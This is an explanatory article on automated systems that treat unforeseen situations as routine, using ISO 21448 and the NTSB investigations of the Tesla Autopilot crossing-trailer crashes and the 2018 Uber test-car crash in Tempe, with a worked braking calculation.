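# Incidents in which automated systems handled an unforeseen situation as routine

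## What it means to treat an unforeseen situation as routine

An automated system can meet a situation for which its designers provided no suitable response and carry on as if nothing were unusual. A household thermostat does this when someone leaves a window open on a winter night. Because the room stays colder than the setting, the thermostat keeps the boiler running until morning. No part has broken. The thermostat has the data to show that the room has not warmed after hours of heating, which does not happen in a closed room, but its rule uses only the latest temperature reading.

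More serious failures of this kind, some of them fatal, have occurred in driving, share trading and aviation, and lately among AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks such as editing files or running commands with little supervision. The same terms describe them in every field. An *unforeseen situation* is one for which the system's designers had provided no suitable response, whether or not they could have predicted it. A *sign of novelty* is information available at the time indicating that the situation differed from those the system was built for. A *routine response* is the action the system takes in ordinary conditions, or a standard procedure written for a different event. For the thermostat, these are the open window, the temperature that does not rise, and running the boiler.

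Whether a situation is unforeseen does not depend on how rare it is. Most cars never have a crash that sets off an airbag, but engineers designed the airbag for that crash. Open windows are common, yet the thermostat has no response designed for them.

A system can also fail in conditions its designers anticipated. If the thermostat's sensor sticks at 15 degrees in a closed room, the boiler runs all night too, but the cause is a broken part and the conditions are ordinary. However, a broken part can itself create an unforeseen situation if the designers gave the rest of the system no suitable response to its false readings.

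### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard for cars that behave dangerously even though their electrical and electronic systems have no faults. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases where, for example, the software cannot perceive the surroundings correctly or the decision-making algorithm does something nobody expected. An older series of standards, ISO 26262, deals with faults in those systems. In a forerunner of ISO 21448, ISO (2019) gave the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway.

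The 2019 text sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know of them and whether the car handles them safely:

| Area | Scenarios | Aim during development |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, safe | Keep or enlarge |
| 2 | Known, unsafe | Shrink, by improving the function or restricting its use, so that scenarios move to area 1 |
| 3 | Unknown, unsafe | Shrink as far as acceptable effort allows; each scenario found moves to area 2 |
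| 4 | Unknown, safe | None |

The 2022 edition keeps the four areas but replaces "unsafe" with "hazardous", meaning that the scenario causes hazardous behaviour. ISO has since begun a second edition, which the Serbian standards institute, ISS, listed as a working draft in July 2026.

An unknown scenario can consist entirely of familiar factors. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 literature review, follows earlier work in treating a scenario as a combination of factors such as heavy rain, glare, a slippery road or a car that cuts in. The review traces an unknown dangerous scenario either to a factor nobody had considered or to a new combination of familiar ones. For example, engineers may have tested glare and crossing traffic separately but never together.

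The areas also help distinguish a scenario's rarity from its other properties. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, note that in the 2022 edition the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. Risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs and how badly it can end. One common scenario in area 2 may therefore pose more risk than a thousand rare ones in area 3.

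Nobody can empty area 3, and it is hard to measure. In *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (SOTIF abbreviates the standard's title), Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023) note that ISO offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no metric for the size of the hazardous set. They reviewed 159 articles on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not yet meet the standard's requirements.

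An unforeseen situation, as defined above, can lie in area 2 or in area 3, because "known" in ISO 21448 means known to the developers. If they know of a dangerous scenario but release the car before giving it a suitable response, the car is no better equipped than if they had never heard of the scenario. The four areas also don't cover whether a car in such a scenario has information that would mark the scenario as strange. Other parts of the standard touch on this. In ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the later edition, a "fallback" is a response in which the driver or the system takes over the driving or brings the car to a safer state after detecting a problem, so it only helps if the problem is detected.

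### Foreseeable situations and omissions

In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing a street away from a crosswalk, and several Tesla cars have hit trailers crossing the road. Calling these situations unforeseen sounds odd, because pedestrians cross away from crosswalks every day and trucks cross highways wherever a side road meets one. A critic can fairly object that the engineers left something out, and that calling the situations unforeseen excuses them by suggesting bad luck.

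The objection is right about the facts and, in some cases, about the blame. That is why the definition depends on what the designers provided, not on what they could have predicted. The 2021 draft contains a similar idea. ISO uses "insufficiency of specification" for a specification, possibly incomplete, that leads to hazardous behaviour under particular conditions, and adds that such a gap can be known or unknown at a given time. One example is a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) attributes this tolerance for incomplete requirements to the complexity of public roads. That complexity is a good reason to expect some gaps in every system, but it doesn't excuse any particular gap.

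Judging whether the designers should have seen a situation coming requires separate evidence, such as an earlier crash of the same kind, a test result, or an internal warning. After the first fatal Tesla crash into a crossing trailer, in 2016, the scenario was known and unsafe, whatever its status before. Where such evidence exists, "omission" better describes what the designers did. These incidents still belong with cases nobody could have foreseen because the engineering problem inside the machine is the same. A car that detects an object it cannot identify has the same information whether its engineers forgot about people who cross mid-block or could never have imagined the object.

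### The questions asked of each case

The same questions apply to every incident, roughly in the order in which information moves through a system:

1. Was a sign of novelty present in the world at the time?
2. Did a sensor or a data feed capture it?
3. Did the software compute it, that is, turn the raw signal into an object, a number or a warning?
4. Did the result reach the component that decides what to do?
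5. Did that component give it enough weight to change the action?
6. Did the system ask a person?

For the thermostat, the answers to the first two questions are yes, because the window is open and the sensor measures a temperature that does not rise. The answer to the third is no, because the program does not calculate how long the boiler has run without raising the temperature. The remaining questions therefore do not apply.

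The first "no" usually shows what needs repair. If no sensor captured the sign, the system needs a better sensor or a restriction on where it may operate. If the sign arrived but the system gave it too little weight, the system needs a different rule, though reacting to weaker signs will also produce more false alarms (warnings or emergency reactions when nothing is wrong).

A "yes" to the third question needs careful interpretation. Software can register something odd and then label it as something familiar, or mistake it for a different emergency and start the procedure written for that one. In both cases, much of the system has processed the information, but the response is still routine.

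### Partial automation, full automation and the operational design domain

For a car, the meaning of the sixth question depends on who is supposed to be driving. The usual vocabulary comes from the engineering association SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, bases its rules on these levels, and its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines the ones relevant here.

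At Level 2, *partial driving automation*, the software steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Levels 3 to 5 are *automated driving systems*, which perform the whole driving task. A Level 3 system does so in some circumstances and needs a person ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person within a limited domain, and a Level 5 system has no domain limits. SAE reserves "full driving automation" for Level 5, but in ordinary speech people use it for any car that drives with nobody at the wheel, including today's driverless taxis, which are Level 4.

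Even specialists have trouble with the terms. Kim (2026) observes that SAE wrote the taxonomy for experts, but the media and the public now use it too. NHTSA acknowledges on its crash data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that companies have in the past reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and vice versa.

With partial automation (Level 2), a driver is already present, so the software does not have to request help. A driver who is watching may notice a sign that the software misses. But ISO listed driver inattention at Level 2 among the forms of misuse that manufacturers can reasonably foresee and should allow for. In a driverless car, nobody on board has the duty to watch, so the software has to refer uncertain cases to someone elsewhere. This is called *remote assistance*, in which a distant person supplies information or advice while the car still does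 the driving.

The *operational design domain* is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which engineers designed a system to work. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of one feature designed for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A car that leaves its domain without detecting the change is treating an unforeseen situation as routine. For this reason, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* counts enforcement of the domain as part of safety, and Birkemeyer and colleagues want tests on both sides of its boundary to check that the system can tell which side it is on. Defining a domain does not remove the problem, however, because unforeseen situations also occur inside it.

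### Who investigates, and with what records

Most of the detailed evidence on such incidents comes from public investigators, whose powers and purposes differ. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US federal agency, investigates aviation accidents and selected road crashes. It determines a probable cause and issues recommendations but cannot enforce them. When an airliner crashes abroad, the country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation.

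NHTSA is a regulator. Its 2025 order requires named companies to report certain crashes, and it can investigate suspected defects. An investigation may lead to a safety recall, in which the manufacturer formally notifies NHTSA of a defect and its remedy, now often a software update. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees US securities markets and can bring cases against firms that break its rules. SEC orders often come from settlements in which the firm neither admits nor denies the findings, and manufacturers write the defect descriptions in recalls. A long NTSB report is usually the best of the three sources on how a machine works internally.

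The records matter as much as the investigator. Airliners carry flight data and cockpit voice recorders, and exchanges and brokers keep time-stamped records of orders and trades. The equivalent for AI agents is the history of commands and messages, which the developer or the customer holds and may or may not publish.

The available records vary most for cars. According to NHTSA, automated driving systems tend to have relatively advanced recording, whereas many Level 2 systems record little about the circumstances of a crash, and the manufacturer may never hear of one unless the owner reports it. So the third, fourth and fifth questions, on what the software computed and did with the result, are often answerable for a driverless test car but may be unanswerable for a privately owned car with partial automation. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep two of the most useful items confidential,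 the written account of what happened and whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

An investigator who reads a log after a crash already knows which of its thousands of entries mattered. That knowledge wasn't available to the system, or to its engineers when they set its thresholds. People who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, an error psychologists call hindsight bias. The best protection would be a count of how often the same sign appeared when nothing went wrong. A warning that appeared only before a crash is strong evidence of a design failure, but it is much weaker evidence if it also appeared on ten thousand uneventful trips. Published reports seldom include that count, so a clear sign in a log shows that the information existed, but often not how useful it was as a warning.

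Incidents also reach the record because they ended badly. NHTSA's order requires reports only of crashes, and for Level 2 systems only of crashes with serious consequences, such as a death, a deployed airbag or a person taken to hospital. A car that met something strange and stopped safely generates no report. The crash counts also cannot be used to calculate a rate. NHTSA warns that they are not statistically representative or adjusted for miles driven, and that a company with better data links may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

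Better evidence is technically feasible. Reichenbächer and colleagues describe on-board recorders that could capture every scenario in which a car made an emergency reaction, a driver unexpectedly took over, or the system brought itself to a minimal-risk state, and note that only customers' cars can supply this data. The records would include strange situations that ended well. Without them, documented cases can show how a sign of novelty got lost inside a system, but not how often that happens.

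## Signs never registered: Tesla Autopilot and crossing trailers

A system can miss a sign that a situation is unfamiliar because no sensor picks it up, or because the software drops the raw signal before turning it into an object. This appears to have happened in two fatal crashes in Florida, nearly three years apart. In each, a Tesla drove at highway speed into the side of a truck's trailer crossing the road and passed underneath it. Neither car braked or warned its driver.

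Both drivers were using Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation. Its two main parts were Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held a chosen speed and slowed for vehicles ahead, and Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The cars also had forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which were separate safety systems.

### Williston, 7 May 2016

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the first crash largely from the car's own data. At 4:36 p.m. on a clear, dry Saturday, a 2015 Model S was heading east on US Highway 27A near Williston when an oncoming truck turned left across its path, towards a side road. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit. The impact tore off the roof, and the car continued about 910 feet, through two wire fences and into a utility pole. The driver, a 40-year-old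 man travelling alone, died.

Neither the Tesla driver nor the car had braked or steered. The truck driver should have given way, but the NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds, which was enough time to react.

The trip had lasted 41 minutes, with Autopilot on for 37 of them. During that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. The dashboard displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times, and a chime followed six of those times. He then touched the wheel, which restarted the warning sequence. His last input was to raise the cruising speed to 74 mph, 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash.

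The log has no record of the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. Cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but not in the final 1 minute 35 seconds. The software therefore treated the approach to the trailer as driving on an empty road and held the car's speed as usual.

Investigators could not establish what the sensors had picked up. The camera images they recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event, and only Tesla had the tools to retrieve and interpret the rest of the data.

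### Delray Beach, 1 March 2019

The second crash happened just before dawn, at 6:17 a.m. A 2018 Model 3 was going south on US Highway 441 at 69 mph in a 55 mph zone. A truck leaving a farm's driveway slowed at a stop sign without stopping and pulled out across the southbound lanes at about 11 mph. The car hit the trailer just behind its midpoint, lost its roof and coasted another 1,680 feet. The crash killed the car's driver, a 50-year-old man who took that road to work every day.

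The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (January 2020) reports that cruise control started 12.3 seconds before impact and Autosteer 9.9 seconds before. The car detected no force on the steering wheel in the last 7.7 seconds. The collision warning and emergency braking did not activate, as at Williston, and cruise control held the car at 69 mph until impact.

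This time investigators had about six seconds of forward-camera video from Tesla, which shows the truck crossing in front of the car. The camera captured the truck, so the failure was in how the software interpreted the images.

The Tesla had little time to react. A farm security camera recorded another car passing in front of the truck about 4 seconds before the crash, and the truck began to cross only after that. At 69 mph, a car covers roughly 400 feet in 4 seconds. The NTSB judged that an attentive driver would still have seen the truck in time to take evasive action.

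### How the cars combined camera and radar

Emergency braking on the 2015 Model S relied on a forward camera and a radar. Tesla had built it to recognise slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane, which mostly means the backs of vehicles. With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object that the software could not classify as a vehicle, but according to the NTSB, only if the camera and the radar both detected it.

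Tesla did not rely on radar alone because of false alarms, as it explained in a September 2016 blog post reprinted in full in Electrek's *Tesla releases the details of its new radar processing technology*. Metal reflects radar like a mirror, and a dish-shaped piece amplifies the signal, so a discarded soda can may look like a large obstacle. Overhead road signs and bridges are harder still, because the radar return often looks like a collision course when a sign stands on a rise or the road dips under a bridge. Navigation data and GPS height were not accurate enough to tell whether the car would pass underneath, and by the time the road's pitch changed it would be too late to brake.

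A crossing trailer's direction of travel and shape make it harder to tell apart from a sign or a bridge. Radar measures how fast the distance to an object is shrinking. A truck moving straight across the road adds almost nothing to that speed, so the car closes on it at about the car's own speed, just as it would on a fixed object. The bottom edge of the Delray Beach trailer was also 3.6 feet off the ground, with open space below much of its length.

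Tesla seems to have considered this explanation for Williston. flyingpenguin's *Tesla Learning is Oxymoronic* reproduces part of a press report in which company officials gave US Senate staff two theories. In one, the camera and radar both failed to detect the trailer. In the other, only the camera failed, and the software dismissed the radar signal as false, perhaps as an overpass or a sign. The blog is hostile to Tesla and gets the dead man's first name wrong, so it is weak evidence, but the second theory fits Tesla's description of its radar. If that theory is correct, the radar detected the trailer, and the signal was lost one step later than the log suggests.

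### What Tesla, the NTSB and NHTSA each concluded

In its first public explanation, a statement of 30 June 2016, Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed "the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". It added that the trailer's height, its position across the road and the "extremely rare circumstances of the impact" had caused the car to pass underneath. Electrek's *A fatal Tesla Autopilot accident prompts an evaluation by NHTSA* reproduces the statement in full.

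The NTSB concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path, so the system did not identify it. A witness told investigators that sun glare was not a problem, but this does not refute Tesla's explanation, since a camera can fail for lack of contrast without glare. The NTSB named the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting the car driver disengage for so long.

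NHTSA opened a defect investigation after the crash and closed it in January 2017 without finding a defect. In the passages that the NTSB quotes, NHTSA said that emergency braking systems across the industry at that time were meant to avoid rear-end collisions, and that manufacturers had not designed them to work reliably in crossing-path collisions. None of the dozen manufacturers it surveyed claimed that its system would brake for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither the Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a car crossing its path. In a research project begun in 2007, NHTSA had failed to validate tests for the two types of crossing collision closest to the one at Williston.

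If the white trailer and bright sky were to blame for the first crash, a darker trailer or a duller day might have saved the driver. If the system had no reliable response to crossing vehicles, the light made little difference. The Delray Beach crash supports the second explanation, because the result was the same even though the sun had not risen and the trailer had reflective tape along its lower edge. Two crashes cannot show that the system never worked for crossing vehicles, but after the second one Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed the collision warning or the emergency braking to activate for crossing traffic, or to prevent crashes at high speeds.

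The situation was not unusual, though the sequence that took the roof off the car may have been rare. The NTSB cites figures that put intersection crashes at 36 percent of all crashes. When researchers ranked 17 kinds of heavy-truck crash by total cost, a straight crossing at a junction without signals came second.

### The radar update of 2016

Four months after the Williston crash, Tesla announced a remedy. Version 8 of its software would make radar a primary sensor that could trigger braking without confirmation from the camera. The software would handle six times as many radar objects as before and compare snapshots taken every tenth of a second to separate real objects from stray reflections.

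Tesla planned to use its customers' cars to learn which signs and bridges to ignore. According to the company's post, which Electrek reprinted, the cars would at first only record where radar detected stationary objects and compare when they would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars passed an object safely, Tesla would add its location to a list of things to ignore. The list would have helped a car tell that an object was new, such as a trailer across the road where earlier cars had recorded no large metal object. Once the data showed that false braking would be rare, cars would begin to brake mildly on radar alone, and eventually at full strength when a collision was about 99.99 percent certain.

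Tesla's post promised that the car would almost always brake correctly, "even if a UFO were to land on the freeway in zero visibility conditions". Its chief executive, Elon Musk, told reporters that the company was confident the radar would detect "anything metallic or dense" and start braking, Fortune (2016) reported. He also said Tesla believed the new version would have avoided a crash like the one at Williston, according to Inverse's *Radar in Tesla's Autopilot Update will See Beyond Human Eyes*.

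The Delray Beach car left the factory after all this, and it did not brake. Tesla told the NTSB that emergency braking required agreement between radar and camera, and that complex or unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification. The camera software had not consistently detected and tracked the truck, and no camera detection ever matched a radar detection. The software may have detected the truck in some frames and lost it in others.

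That account is hard to reconcile with the 2016 announcement. Perhaps false braking never became rare enough for Tesla to switch on full braking by radar alone, or perhaps the Model 3 worked differently. The NTSB did not discuss the earlier plan in its 2020 report.

The NTSB had also proposed a remedy that would not depend on recognising a trailer. Cars and trucks could broadcast their position, speed and heading by radio, so that a car would receive a warning about a crossing truck whatever its shape or colour. One simulation study estimated that such a system could prevent 19 to 35 percent of straight-crossing collisions at intersections if both vehicles had it. Trucks would need the equipment too, but the rule that NHTSA proposed in early 2017 left out heavy commercial vehicles.

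### The signs that were available earlier

The truck was the last sign of trouble in each crash, and the hardest to process in time. Others had been available for longer.

The most useful sign was the type of road. Highway 27A has intersections and private driveways, and the 5-mile stretch of Highway 441 around the second crash had 34 side roads and driveways and 17 gaps in the median. Guards at the farm estimated that 100 large commercial vehicles entered or left it every day. Tesla wrote in the owner's manual that Autosteer was intended "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Vehicles join and leave a limited-access road by ramps, so nothing crosses it. The wording was loose, and NTSB board member Christopher Hart remarked that Highway 27A is arguably a highway. The text that drivers had to accept on screen was clearer, at least in the version that the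 NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reproduces. There, Tesla specified highways with a center divider and "no cross-traffic".

Tesla's software used GPS, commercial map data and speed signs read by the camera to determine the type of road, and it limited Autopilot's speed accordingly. Earlier in the Williston trip, the car had been on a two-lane road without a divider, which Tesla classed as "non-preferred" and where Autopilot could go no more than 5 mph above the speed limit. Highway 27A had a median, so Tesla classed it as "preferred" and allowed up to 90 mph. The classification depended on the divider and did not account for side roads. With a different rule and much the same data, the software could have blocked Autopilot on both highways, or held it to a lower speed, without having to detect trucks.

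The car also had a sign about the driver, which was whether his hands were on the wheel. At Williston it detected no hands for most of 37 minutes and responded with warnings that one touch could cancel. The software could have acted on this pattern, and in version 8 Tesla added a rule that disables Autosteer for the rest of the trip after three warnings. If that rule had been in force, the Williston driver would probably have lost Autosteer before he reached the truck.

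At Delray Beach the same sign, a lack of detected hands on the wheel, was too weak to use. Tesla had shortened the delay before the first warning from minutes to about 25 seconds at that car's speed, but the driver had been without detectable contact for only 7.7 seconds when the car crashed. Even the European rule that the NTSB described in 2017, which required a warning after 15 seconds, would not have produced one in time. The measurement is also crude. The NTSB noted in its report on a 2018 crash that hands can rest on the wheel without registering. The driver's failure to react to a visible truck is better evidence of inattention than the 7.7 seconds without detected contact.

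By the time of the second crash, the first was a sign of the danger, but only Tesla and the regulators could act on it. Tesla changed Autopilot's warnings and radar processing, but drivers could still use the system on any road with adequate lane markings.

### Whether the car or the driver should decide where Autopilot works

In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers build in safeguards to limit their Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for (the operational design domain). It also recommended a better way of checking whether drivers were attentive, because driving is a visual task and a hand on the wheel doesn't show much about where the driver is looking. The other five companies replied with plans that the NTSB found acceptable. By January 2020, Tesla had not officially responded to either recommendation, though it had given investigators a diagram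 of its revised warnings.

Tesla gave its view during the investigation of the 2018 crash, in a statement the NTSB quotes. It argued that under the SAE taxonomy, limits on the operating domain do not apply to Level 2 systems, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe on divided and undivided roads as long as the driver remained attentive and ready to take control. The NTSB, however, interprets the same taxonomy to mean that manufacturers should define the operating domain of such features.

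There is a reasonable case for Tesla's position. A driver who watches the road, as Level 2 requires, is no worse off if the software cannot detect a crossing truck. Ordinary cruise control also works on roads with junctions and will not brake for a truck, yet few people think it should switch itself off there. A driver can judge things that a map leaves out, such as how busy a side road is. Tesla also claimed in its 2016 statement that Autopilot with an attentive driver was statistically safer than manual driving. The NTSB did not accept that anyone could yet know this, and asked NHTSA to collect data on the miles driven with such systems so that the claim could be tested.

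The argument depends on Tesla's condition, "as long as the driver remains attentive". The NTSB cited decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and Autosteer takes over steering, a task that does much to keep drivers' eyes on the road. At Williston, the car had a rough measurement indicating that the driver was not attentive, yet Autopilot kept running. Hart added that few owners read the manual and that the name "Autopilot" may lead the public to think they need not pay attention. The evidence from these two drivers suggests that designers have to expect inattention and build limits into the car rather than leave the choice of road to the driver.

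Such limits would not have prevented every Autopilot death. In March 2018 a Model X in Mountain View, California, steered out of its lane at a highway interchange and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph, killing the driver, who was probably distracted by a game on his phone, according to the NTSB. A rule against using Autopilot on roads with cross traffic would have allowed it there, because the highway had ramps and a divider. At Delray Beach, by contrast, the driver switched Autosteer on less than ten seconds before the impact. If the system had refused to engage, he would have been steering by hand and probably looking ahead.

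The NTSB had also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that manufacturers built in these safeguards. NHTSA replied that it had no current plans to do so, and would use its authority if it found a trend of safety defects or incidents in which a system "did not perform as designed". That standard suits broken parts better than these crashes, because a car that was not designed to detect crossing trailers is performing as designed when it holds its speed towards one. The NTSB named both Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot's use and NHTSA's failure to develop a verification method as contributing causes of the Delray Beach crash.

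## Signs registered and thrown away: the Uber test car in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her and tracked her until the impact. The Tesla's log at Williston, by contrast, had no record of the truck. Uber gave investigators a detailed record of those seconds, so it is fairly clear what the software computed and what it did with the result.

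The main account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. An employee, the "vehicle operator", sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was heading north in the right-hand lane of Mill Avenue at about the speed limit of 45 mph. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road from the median, moving from the car's left to its right. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet farther north. The car hit her at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

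The car was inside its operational design domain. Uber allowed its test cars in Tempe to drive themselves on mapped routes other than highways, at up to 45 mph, day or night, in most weather. The road was dry and lit by street lamps.

### What the software recorded

The car had eight radars, a set of cameras and, on the roof, a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The software gave each object it detected one of four labels: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", which meant that it could not identify the object. It then predicted the object's path and planned the car's own movements around it. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, and the final report both set out what happened to Herzberg's label:

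| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | No reaction |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Not moving | No reaction |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving | No reaction |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No reaction |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between not moving and along the left lane | Planned to slow for a right turn ahead |
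| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving | No reaction |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No reaction |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane | Planned to pass her on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Classed the situation as an emergency and held back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

The software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car slowed by about 1 mph between 3.8 and 1.5 seconds before impact, but only because its route turned right at the next junction. At 1.5 seconds the software planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. The plan might have worked for a stationary object, but 0.3 seconds later it was no longer possible.

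### The rules for predicting a path

The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history. The goal was what an object with that label normally does in that place, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. The tracking history was the list of positions where the software had already detected the object.

When the software changed an object's label, such as from "vehicle" to "other" or from "other" to "bicycle", it stopped using the object's earlier positions and made a new prediction as if the object had just appeared. The NTSB does not give Uber's reason for this rule. One possible reason is that a changed label can mean the software has confused two nearby objects, so the old positions might belong to the wrong one.

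The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other" because it had no basis for predicting where the object was heading. It treated the object as stationary, and as a possible obstacle only if the object was directly in the car's path.

The software also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still use the person's measured speed to predict that they would cross the road, but only if it kept detecting them and kept classifying them as a pedestrian.

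Herzberg walked steadily across the road, but under these rules the software treated her as a series of short-lived objects that were either standing still or travelling north in the next lane. Until the last change, each time the lidar data changed her label to "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software first predicted no movement. If the label stayed the same, the software built up a little history and predicted that she would follow the lane. In a tenth of a second she would have walked about half a foot, apparently too little to outweigh the assumption that vehicles and bicycles keep to their lanes. At the last change, 1.2 seconds before impact, the new label, "bicycle", came with a goal at once, and by then the predicted path was in the car's own lane.

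Press reports concentrated on the crosswalk rule. The software could identify pedestrians anywhere, but it could not assign them the goal of crossing mid-block. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported instead that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. One sentence in the NTSB's final report can be read that way, but the report's detailed description contradicts it. The NTSB lists the missing goal among the reasons for the wrong predictions, yet the rule never took effect because the software never labelled the victim a pedestrian. The rule still shows that the designers had made little provision for people who cross mid-block.

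### What the erased positions would have shown

The final report gives enough measurements for a rough estimate of how useful the discarded history would have been. At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 10 feet from the median curb. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the curb, so she had covered about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or about 6 feet per second.

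Each through lane was 13.6 feet wide, so at that pace she needed about 2.3 seconds to cross one. A straight-line projection from those two positions has her entering the car's lane about 1.6 seconds before the car arrives and leaving it about 0.7 seconds after. The two positions and an assumption of constant speed were therefore enough to predict, nearly four seconds before the crash, that she would be in front of the car. The projection fits the log, in which the software placed her partly in the car's lane 1.5 seconds before the crash.

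The estimate uses rounded distances, and live sensor readings are noisier than the figures investigators calculated afterwards. Still, the margin is large enough to allow for considerable error.

### The changing label as a sign of novelty

The changing labels were evidence that something was unusual. A car normally keeps the label "car" as another vehicle approaches it. Herzberg's label changed at five moments listed in the log and several more times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. This pattern suggests an object that fits none of the available categories well. A person pushing a bicycle combines two familiar things, and the 2021 review discussed earlier explains many unknown scenarios as such combinations.

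The NTSB describes no component that counted these changes of label or used them to measure uncertainty. The software treated each label as certain until the next one replaced it. Each change erased the object's history, so the harder it was for the software to identify Herzberg, the fewer of its measurements of her movement it could use. The label "other", for objects the software could not identify, also led to the least cautious prediction, that the object would stay where it was.

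The software lost the two kinds of evidence at different points. It never turned the changing labels into a warning, so the answer to the third question asked of each case (did the software compute the sign?) is no. It did compute the pedestrian's positions, but the path-prediction function stopped using them whenever the label changed, so for her movement the first "no" comes at the fourth question.

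Uber could have made the car slow down whenever an object near its path kept changing label. Whether this would have been practical depends on how often labels changed on uneventful trips, which the NTSB does not report. If roadside bushes constantly changed label, the rule would have produced constant false alarms, a problem that a later section examines. Keeping an object's earlier positions would have been a less disruptive fix, because it gives the software more information without requiring the car to react to every doubtful object.

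### When the car had to start braking

A simplified calculation shows how late the software's decision came. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) and its jerk, the rate at which braking could build up, to 5 m/s³. The calculation is for a car that approaches at a constant 20 m/s (about 45 mph) on a straight, flat road, has no brake delay, and must stop completely.

1. Braking takes 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to build up to its limit. In that time the car loses ½ × 5 × 1.4² = 4.9 m/s and travels 20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 ≈ 25.7 metres.
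2. The car is now moving at 15.1 m/s. At a steady 7 m/s², it needs another 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 metres to stop.
3. The total is about 42 metres. A car moving at 20 m/s covers that distance in 2.1 seconds, so braking had to begin about 2.1 seconds before the moment of impact.

At the deadline for braking, 2.1 seconds before impact, the software had labelled Herzberg a bicycle and predicted a path along the left lane, clear of the car. It first placed her partly in the car's lane 0.6 seconds after the deadline and classed the situation as an emergency 0.9 seconds after it, when the car was about 22 metres from her, roughly half the distance it needed to stop. A projection made 3.9 seconds before impact would have come 1.8 seconds before the deadline.

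The limit on jerk accounts for much of the stopping distance. If the brakes had reached 7 m/s² at once, the car would have stopped in about 29 metres, and it could have started braking as late as 1.4 seconds before impact to avoid the collision.

The car also did not need to stop completely. The damage to its front was slightly to the passenger's side, so Herzberg had probably passed the middle of the car when it hit her. If the car had arrived a little later, it might have missed her.

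### One second without braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of braking or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. It then held back all emergency braking for one second, a feature Uber called *action suppression*. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB it added the feature because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. At 43 mph, the car travelled about 19 metres in that second.

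If the car could then still avoid the collision within its braking limits, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

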